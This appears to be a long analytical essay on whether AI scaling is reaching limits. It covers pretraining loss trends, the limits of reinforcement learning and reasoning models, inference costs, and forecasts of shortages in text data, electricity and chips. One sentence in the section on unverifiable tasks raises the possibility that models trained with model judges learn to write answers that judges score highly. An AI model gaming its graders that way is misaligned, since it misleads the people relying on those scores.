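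The figures in 机器之心's article show the loss falling about twice as fast after April 2026 as before, a milder change than the sharp downward turn the article describes. The average fall was about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and about 0.04 a year from Mythos Preview to Anthropic's best internal model, which had a loss of 0.225 in November. This comparison exaggerates the change a little, because Anthropic dates the internal model by when it had the model and the others by when it released them.

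Anthropic's figures therefore support the view that pretraining kept improving, and they give some support to the view that the improvement accelerated, though by much less than OpenAI's sevenfold change. The difference may be because OpenAI had neglected pretraining for longer and had more to catch up on, or because Ord is partly right.

### Who was right about which years

Sutskever and the reporters were largely right about OpenAI for 2023 to 2025. The loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Sutskever presumably knew some of this firsthand, since he had been OpenAI's chief scientist until May 2024. Altman's "no wall" was true of AI progress as a whole, because OpenAI's reasoning models were about to improve quickly by other means, but it was misleading as an answer to reports about pretraining.

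It is much less clear that OpenAI had run into a limit. In early 2025 it had a model with a distinctly lower loss, but withdrew it because it was too expensive. GPT-4o had about the same loss as GPT-4, but a million tokens of input cost $2.50 by late 2024, compared with $30 for GPT-4 when it came out. At least some of the improvement in methods seems to have gone into making models cheaper, which doesn't show up in a graph of loss. Of the three explanations for the slowdown, the best supported is that the scaling law held but the gains were not worth their price. Practical failures played some part, and nobody has shown that the law broke.

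Amodei's record is mixed. His expectation that scaling would continue has held up well, but Claude's pretraining loss was flat when he stated it. Pichai's remark that the hill was steeper fairly described both companies' figures for the following year.

People who thought pretraining was finished were wrong about 2026. OpenAI's loss fell further that year than in the previous three, and even if part of this is an artifact of the test, Anthropic's loss kept falling too. Sutskever's forecast that pretraining will end has no date, so it could still come true. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's figures as vindication of his claim the previous year that pretraining was merely boring. He was right about 2026, but when he first made the claim in 2025, the losses of OpenAI's main models were close to a plateau.

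Kaplan attributes most of the recent improvement to better algorithms, which lower the loss at every level of compute, so the gains don't mean that adding compute now brings greater returns. Faisal reports that Kaplan and his fellow founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is at most about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, and at b = 0.05 a fivefold increase removes only 8% of the reducible loss. A 2024 forecast that larger runs alone would bring smaller and smaller gains per dollar would have been sound, but it was a mistake to assume that developers would only make the runs larger.

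Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with training compute instead of dates. That would separate the effect of bigger runs from the effect of better methods, but neither company has published such a graph for its recent models.

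## Limits of reinforcement learning and reasoning models

OpenAI kept improving its models with reinforcement learning (RL) while the pretraining losses of its main models hardly changed. It previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and released a much stronger one, o3, in April 2025. By then, critics were arguing that RL would also stop producing gains. Some thought it would become too expensive. Others thought that it taught models nothing new, or that reasoning models failed once a problem was hard enough.

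### How a model learns from its own attempts

In the most common method of RL on tasks that a program can check, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model tries each problem several times and earns a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The training procedure then gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

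If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that help, such as checking its work, without anyone showing it how to reason.

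If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that this happens on problems beyond the model's current ability, the ones it would need to learn from to extend that ability.

### The cost of more RL

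Reinforcement learning (RL) for early reasoning models was cheap. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $1 million on RL for its R1 model, roughly a fifth of what it spent on pretraining. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3, which it released four months after o1, as it had for o1.

At that pace, RL compute would grow a thousandfold a year, while the total training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold. If RL started at 1% of the total, it would catch up in about ten months. After that, developers could expand RL only as fast as total training compute, and Epoch AI thought progress in reasoning models might slow. RL had caught up at xAI by July 2025, when the company launched Grok 4 and showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining.

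Toby Ord, who later questioned OpenAI's loss figures, made a more pessimistic argument in October 2025. He compared two graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. Both show its score on AIME, a hard high school math competition, but one varies the RL compute and the other varies the inference compute. His reasoning was:

1. Using 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.
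2. Using 100 times the RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase.
3. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Where inference takes a factor of 10², or 100, RL takes 10⁴, or 10,000.

A later graph for o3 fit this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000 times. Each step from one numbered GPT model to the next had required about 100 times the pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a step through inference would take about 1,000 times the inference compute. Ord estimated that matching it through RL would take twice as many tenfold increases, or a million times the RL compute.

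RL had still been a bargain, because it started so small. If pretraining costs 1 unit, the total changes like this:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Rise in total from the last tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Ord thought developers might manage one more cheap tenfold increase. He expected any appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later, not in 2026.

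Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) accepts much of this but calls the evidence thin. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the o1 graphs, so Ord estimated the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also steepen the slope. In one comparison, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute.

The comparison comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise during RL. They fitted an S-curve:

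R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

- R(C) is the model's success rate on held-out problems after an amount C of RL compute.
- R₀ is its success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

If B is 2, close to one of their estimates for their best method, a model makes half of its eventual gain by C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid, so compute beyond that adds very little. When they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, it closely predicted the next 50,000.

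Each of these curves describes one model, one method and one set of problems, and any score that can't exceed 100% has to level off, so the results don't prove that there is a scaling wall. Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, and allowing longer answers raised it too. A larger model beat the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

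### Does RL teach a model anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems it solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

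RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

A user who asks once is much better off with the second model, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models with up to 32 billion weights. The RL-trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but their starting models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then solved more. On a set of math and science problems called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight starting model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts. The starting models could solve nearly every problem that their RL-trained versions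 could. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve.

The researchers concluded that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. As evidence, they showed that the model before RL assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. They left open whether much more RL, or training on tasks in which the model acts over many steps, would change the result.

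Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that models often reach the right number by bad reasoning, so allowing many attempts rewards luck. They had another model judge the reasoning and counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, an RL-trained model stayed ahead of its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts. But luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On one test, Yue and colleagues had checked by hand 25 of the hardest problems the starting model solved, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid solution. Programs also rarely pass a full set of tests by luck.

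Later experiments found that RL can either shrink or expand the range of problems a model can solve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that RL usually reduced the share of math problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the starting model rarely succeeded, RL on math problems raised the share solved from 34% to 51%. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. After RL, it solved 96.3% of the test problems, while its starting model solved 85.7% in 256 attempts. The RL-trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

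In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined 20 published models and found that solving problems their starting models couldn't solve added at most 2.1 percentage points to their scores. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or making fewer mistakes. The starting models were already reasoning models, so they had less left to learn, and Yang allowed only eight attempts per problem.

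*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a sensible way to reconcile these results. If a model sometimes solves a whole problem, RL makes it succeed more often. If it has all the necessary skills but has never combined them, RL can teach the combination, provided that the model produces it at least occasionally. If it lacks one of the skills, it needs some other training first. In experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every separate skill still learned nothing from RL because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start learning.

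Cai and colleagues used a similar remedy on larger models. In each of three rounds, they trained a model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of the model's ability, then applied RL. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Part of that gain came from the teacher's solutions, but developers can combine methods, so a limit on RL alone may not limit their models.

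### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need at least 31 and 10 disks need at least 1,023.

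Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

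Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. Lawsen later described it as partly a joke, and it had errors of its own, but two of its objections were sound:

- **Output limits.** Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. Even at two tokens per move, the list would not fit in the 64,000 tokens the models were allowed. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves instead, the models wrote one.
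- **Unsolvable cases.** In a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, no solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The Apple team had counted these cases as failures.

Neither objection explains where the failures began. The models were already failing at around ten disks, and the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks would have fit within the limit. One model also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

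Small, steady errors explain part of the collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right has a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake, and one that gets 99% right has almost no chance, by the same arithmetic that LeCun used against language models. The score can therefore collapse suddenly without a sudden change in how well the model reasons, although these errors don't explain why the models wrote less.

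### GPT-5 and the "age of research"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of expectations. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and a New Yorker essay discussed what would happen if AI didn't get much better. Many people compared the improvement with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But as Wildeford noted in *GPT-5*, o1 and o3 had already surprised people in between, so much of the improvement since GPT-4 was no longer new. GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling, because it was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

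Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave a more careful assessment that month in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought that a large increase in RL might bring unusually fast progress in 2025, but METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but without any very large jump. He forecast slower acceleration rather than a plateau, lowering his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

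Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Early growth appeared faster. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.5 hours on METR's revised tasks, so the early 2026 estimate of 12 hours implies a doubling about every three and a half months. But the 12-hour estimate is too uncertain to rule out his forecast.

In November 2025, a year after saying that pretraining gains had plateaued, Ilya Sutskever said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the field was returning to an "age of research" after an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform AI. His main reason was that models do far better on tests than in ordinary work, perhaps because developers choose RL tasks that resemble the tests. He compared such a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has worse judgment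 than a talented student who practices for 100 hours.

Some listeners took this to mean that progress would stall. Sutskever corrected them a few days later, writing that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing.

### What reasoning costs

If models improved mainly by thinking longer, each answer would become more expensive. Ord had warned about this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). An early version of o3 scored 88% on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles at about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $3. Ord assumed that costs would fall about fourfold a year, so closing this thousandfold gap would take five years.

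The price fell much faster. In December 2025 the foundation that runs the test reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times less than the foundation's estimate for o3. That is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability usually falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year, and warns that tests may exaggerate the drop.

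Ord argued that if spending per task grew faster than the length of the tasks, the best models would become less and less competitive with human workers. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why higher spending per task doesn't by itself show that this is happening. A model that does eight hours of work instead of one should use more compute, just as a person would charge more. The useful measure is the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task.

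*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, another Redwood analysis, calculates this fraction from METR's data. For tasks near the limit of what each model can do, successful attempts by recent models cost about 3% of what a person would, and the fraction did not rise as models improved. Capping spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed the growth in time horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

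The analysis also identifies a flaw in Ord's calculation. He took the budget per task at which a model's time horizon stopped growing and divided it by that horizon. But the budget has to cover the longest tasks the model can complete, which are much longer than the horizon, so the resulting hourly cost is too high. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but the tasks it completed of that length had a median cost of $1.29.

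The 3% figure is probably too low for typical work, because it leaves out failed attempts and models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks. Including failures considerably raised the costs of some early reasoning models, but there was still no upward trend. So far, then, there is little support for the fear that progress depended on ever higher spending relative to human wages.

Ord may still be right that RL compute brings poor returns. Nobody has increased it a millionfold since 2025, and Anthropic attributes most of its recent gains to better algorithms. It is too early to judge Ord's prediction of a slowdown from 2027.

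### Mathematics as a test

In July 2025, a month after *The Illusion of Thinking* appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, reaching the gold medal standard. In 2026, AI systems solved open research problems.

These results refute the broad reading of Apple's experiment, that reasoning models collapse on anything sufficiently complex. The Riemann proof is very long, and the proof checker would have rejected it if a single step were invalid. The experiment still shows that models can lose track of long solutions when they have to write out every move without tools, whereas the mathematician and Claude could find and repair errors with the checker's help. It seems that a model that loses track of a thousand disk moves may still be good at mathematics, just as a good mathematician may be unable to multiply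 two twenty-digit numbers in their head.

The proof is less direct evidence against Yue and colleagues' claim. Nobody has published how Claude would have done without RL, and better pretraining and a mathematician's guidance also contributed. The model before RL might, in principle, have produced every step.

For long tasks, however, that possibility means very little. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 correct steps, and the starting model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10⁴⁶, so it would fail in any feasible number of attempts. If RL raises the rate to 99.9%, the chance becomes 37%. RL has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now complete a proof that was impossible in practice. The forecast that RL would limit models to what they could already do was therefore wrong about long tasks, even if the experiments behind it were sound.

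### Where nobody can check the answer

Mathematics is also the subject where RL should work best, because a program can check a proof completely. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the standard method "fundamentally constrained" to tasks of this kind. Epoch AI was similarly unsure in 2025 how well reasoning training would carry over to less clear-cut work. The models' poor results on METR's and Epoch AI's open-ended tasks in November 2026 suggest that this doubt has held up better than the forecasts of a general stall.

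Developers can replace the checking program with another model that judges the answers, though a model is much more likely than a proof checker to accept a well-written mistake. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that using a model as the judge improved small models at following open-ended instructions as well as at math and physics. But models also graded the tests of open-ended work, so some of the gain may have come from learning to write answers that such models score highly.

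## Shortages of data, electricity and chips

Some forecasters predict that scaling will end because developers will run out of an input, such as text or electricity, even if their training methods still work. Demand for the input usually multiplies every year in these forecasts, while the supply grows slowly or not at all. The forecaster extends both trends and treats the date when they cross as the end of scaling.

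Suppose developers now use an amount D of the input, multiply it by g each year, and can draw on a fixed stock S. They reach the limit after t years, when D·gᵗ = S, so

t = ln(S / D) / ln g

In 2024 the largest known training sets held about 10 trillion tokens of text, and the historical growth rate was about 2.4 times a year. Here is how the answer depends on the other numbers:

| Usable stock of text | Yearly growth in demand | Years until demand reaches the stock |
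|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.4 times | 3.9 |
| 600 trillion tokens | 2.4 times | 4.7 |
| 3,000 trillion tokens | 2.4 times | 6.5 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 1.5 times | 8.4 |

Doubling the stock of data delays the point at which demand reaches it by less than ten months, and a tenfold increase delays it by only about two and a half years. Slower growth in demand makes a bigger difference. Such a forecast is therefore less sensitive to errors in the estimated stock than to changes in developers' demand, which can make it badly wrong.

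### The forecasts for text

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

The team, from Epoch AI, called its own assumptions unrealistic because they required past trends to continue and ruled out any major improvement in learning from limited data. Some of the staff also estimated the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040, and their combined estimate was only about 20%. The team was not forecasting that scaling would hit a wall in 2024.

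High-quality text did not run out when the 2022 forecast predicted. That forecast was based on a stock of about 10 trillion tokens, but in April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the forecast covered English and Qwen3's training data included 119 languages and some machine-written text.

By then the forecasters had changed their minds. In 2024 they rewrote their paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022), with a new estimate of the stock:

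1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text each and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the total at about 510 trillion tokens.
2. Much of this is repetitive or badly written. They judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse.
3. A model can learn from the same text more than once. They assumed that repetition could make the text worth up to five times as much.

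Epoch AI's summary of its paper *Will we run out of data?* estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch now expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

Most of the change came from other researchers' findings that carefully filtered web pages can make better training data than collections of books and papers, and that training on the same text several times does little harm. These findings raised the estimated stock of text about thirtyfold. By the formula above, that should delay the crossing by 3.9 years, almost exactly how far the date moved.

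The revised date also depends on how much developers *overtrain* their models, which means training a smaller model on more text than would give the best result for the training budget. Many do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward by about a year.

The forecasters also didn't expect progress to stop when the text ran out. Developers could keep making models larger while training them on the same text. The team estimated that this would be equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains leveled off. They expected someone to have found other data, or a way to need less of it, by then.

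### What developers used instead

Hiring people to write more text was impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and social media posts could have raised the total stock of text to 3,000 trillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy, and the forecasters thought even this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

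Repeating existing text was an easier way to deal with a shortage of data. The Chinese company Moonshot tried a variation for its Kimi K2 model in 2025, using another model to rewrite articles in different words. A model that made one pass over ten rewritten versions of the articles answered 28.9% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for a model that made ten passes over the originals.

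Rewriting is a mild form of *synthetic data*, text that a model produces for training. Such text is plentiful, and OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Its quality is a problem, because when models train repeatedly on other models' output, what they produce tends to become more uniform and less realistic. In a commentary on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, The Living Library reports that mixing synthetic and real text can speed up pretraining but has not produced better models than high-quality real text.

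Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and discard the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of checking and needs hardly any new human text, so developers who shifted spending to it reduced their need for more web text.

Demand for text may have grown more slowly than the forecasters assumed. Under the 2022 Chinchilla recipe, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per weight, so a model trained with C operations needs about √(20C/6) tokens, or 18 trillion for 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Even at 200 tokens per weight, each would have needed at most about 58 trillion tokens, far below the estimated stock of 300 trillion.

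The leading companies keep the sizes of their training sets secret, so this is an inference from one company's compute. The median date of 2028 has also not yet arrived. But if the largest training sets are anywhere near these sizes, developers will probably reach the limit later than 2028, because their demand for text is no longer growing 2.4-fold every year.

### How long compute could keep growing

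In 2018, researchers at OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between AlexNet in 2012 and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, a 300,000-fold increase. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined how long this growth could last.

*AI and Compute* calculated that if the trend continued, training a single model would, by the end of 2025, take every graphics processor in every data center for three years. To finish on time, the developer would have to start at the end of 2022, less than a year after the report came out. CSET concluded it was "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all the obstacles to such growth, including cost and the supply of chips.

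Growth in compute had probably slowed already. Lohn and Musser's own figure for one of the largest models of 2020 was 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, only twice what AlphaGo Zero had used almost three years earlier. A 2021 forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, estimated that staying on the trend would have taken an experiment about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, but nobody was running one.

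*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which means compute has grown roughly 3.2-fold a year since 2020. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than two millionfold over the same period.

Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the old rate could not last. But growth of 3.2 times a year is still much faster than before deep learning, when training compute doubled about every 20 months, according to Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*. Anyone who took their report as a warning that compute would soon stop growing would have been badly wrong.

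Their expectations about what would follow were partly right. They correctly expected developers to rely more on efficient hardware and algorithms. They also thought researchers were likely to turn from brute force to specific applications, like DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but the largest companies put most of their money into general-purpose language models.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

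By 2024, training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest training run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates the largest run that each physical limit would allow.

| Limit | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
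| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | Equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Does not apply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and developers to train for three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's,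 or 6 gigawatts. At the time, all US data centers together used about 20 gigawatts on average.

Chip manufacturers were short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and of *advanced packaging*, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. The processors themselves were not the bottleneck.

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. The model processes a batch of text, adjusts its weights and moves on to the next batch, and each batch has to pass through all the layers in order. Developers can use more chips by making the batches bigger, but past a certain size, bigger batches teach the model little more. Beyond that size, training on more text requires processing more batches one after another, which takes time however many chips the developer owns.

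Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. It did not forecast whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also said that compute, data and algorithms could keep growing exponentially until about 2030, but that experts disagreed about what would happen after that.

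### Power and chips in 2026

None of these shortages had stopped growth by the end of 2026, but some had slowed it. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. The agency says that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding back construction. Developers in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia have planned far more data centers than the grid can support.

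Even so, the agency's projection is slightly higher than the 945 terawatt-hours it gave in April 2025. AI's share of the increase equals about 44 gigawatts of continuous power, seven times the 6 gigawatts or so that Epoch AI thought the largest training run would need. Companies around the world would have to share that power and would use much of it to serve customers, but a 6-gigawatt run still looks possible if one company wants it enough.

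Local opposition could make sites for AI data centers harder to find. In November 2026, American voters rejected the centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). A lost vote can stop a project, though the developer may be able to build somewhere else.

The shortage of memory chips has mainly raised prices. The market research company IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the world's available memory capacity, and it expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 as a result. AI companies have so far outbid phone makers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity still grew 2.6-fold in a year.

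Text became more expensive too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement did not stop Anthropic from training new models.

Training runs have fallen a little behind Epoch AI's path. At fourfold growth a year, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030 would require the largest run of 2026 to use about 8 × 10²⁶. The largest run is estimated to have used 3 × 10²⁶, which is about eight months behind. Such estimates are rough, and a developer may have chosen to use its compute for something else.

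### The AI100 panel

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve, which included Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook.

In its first takeaway, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which are shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference (reprinted in full in Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Constantin explains that the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and considers the compute for leading models too expensive. The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models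 and longer reasoning.

This claim is about one method, and the panel did not forecast a plateau. Its last takeaway is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. The panel had reason to be careful, because Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a notice for a talk by Wooldridge, says that insiders in the field underestimated in 2021 how far scaling would go.

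The panel is right that developers have shifted toward reasoning and better algorithms, but it is less clear that shortages forced them to. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses both fell faster in 2026 than before, which would be unexpected if a shortage of good data had become a serious obstacle. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that AI capability was accelerating, but this could have happened even if pretraining was in trouble, as long as the gains came from elsewhere.

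Anthropic's small training runs may not support the panel, because a leading company that wanted a much larger run in 2026 could probably have found the chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and xAI already had around 200,000 Nvidia chips at one site in 2025. The company would have had to take the chips from paying customers or from research, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute.

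Compute was scarce mainly in the sense that companies had better uses for it. The panel's concern about cost is harder to answer, since the panel also found that "AI is not yet paying its way." Developers have outbid other buyers for memory and power partly with investors' money, so a crash could leave them unable to afford chips even if factories and power stations kept running.

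## Whether a limit on one method halts progress

The AI100 panel thought scaling was running into limits and still expected five more surprising years. Many other forecasters have gone straight from a limit on one method to a plateau in AI as a whole. Their argument has three steps:

1. The leading method has reached its limit, or soon will.
2. Nothing else will make up for it.
3. So AI will plateau.

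Most people who predicted a halt gave evidence that one method was limited but never stated that no other method could replace it. Piekniewski, for example, predicted a winter for the whole field because image classifiers had stopped improving with more computation. Exceptions include Dreyfus, who said outright that progress would have to wait for a different sort of computer, and Thompson and colleagues, who warned of stagnation only if nobody found more efficient methods.

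Measurements of a method can show that it is reaching its limit. To show that there is no substitute, a forecaster has to look at everything else researchers are working on, including secret work inside companies, and judge how soon any of it will be ready.

### How successive methods add up

A new method often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit, which gives an S-curve. If new methods arrive at the right times, total progress can be steady even though every method levels off. In this invented example, each method adds 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 points in its five useful years, and a new one arrives every three years.

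| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Method C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total gain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In year 5, someone who studies only method A will correctly report that it is nearly finished, while the total is still growing by 3 points a year. But if method C never arrives, the yearly gain falls to 2, then 1, then zero. The first six years are the same either way, so steady past growth doesn't show that a new method is coming.

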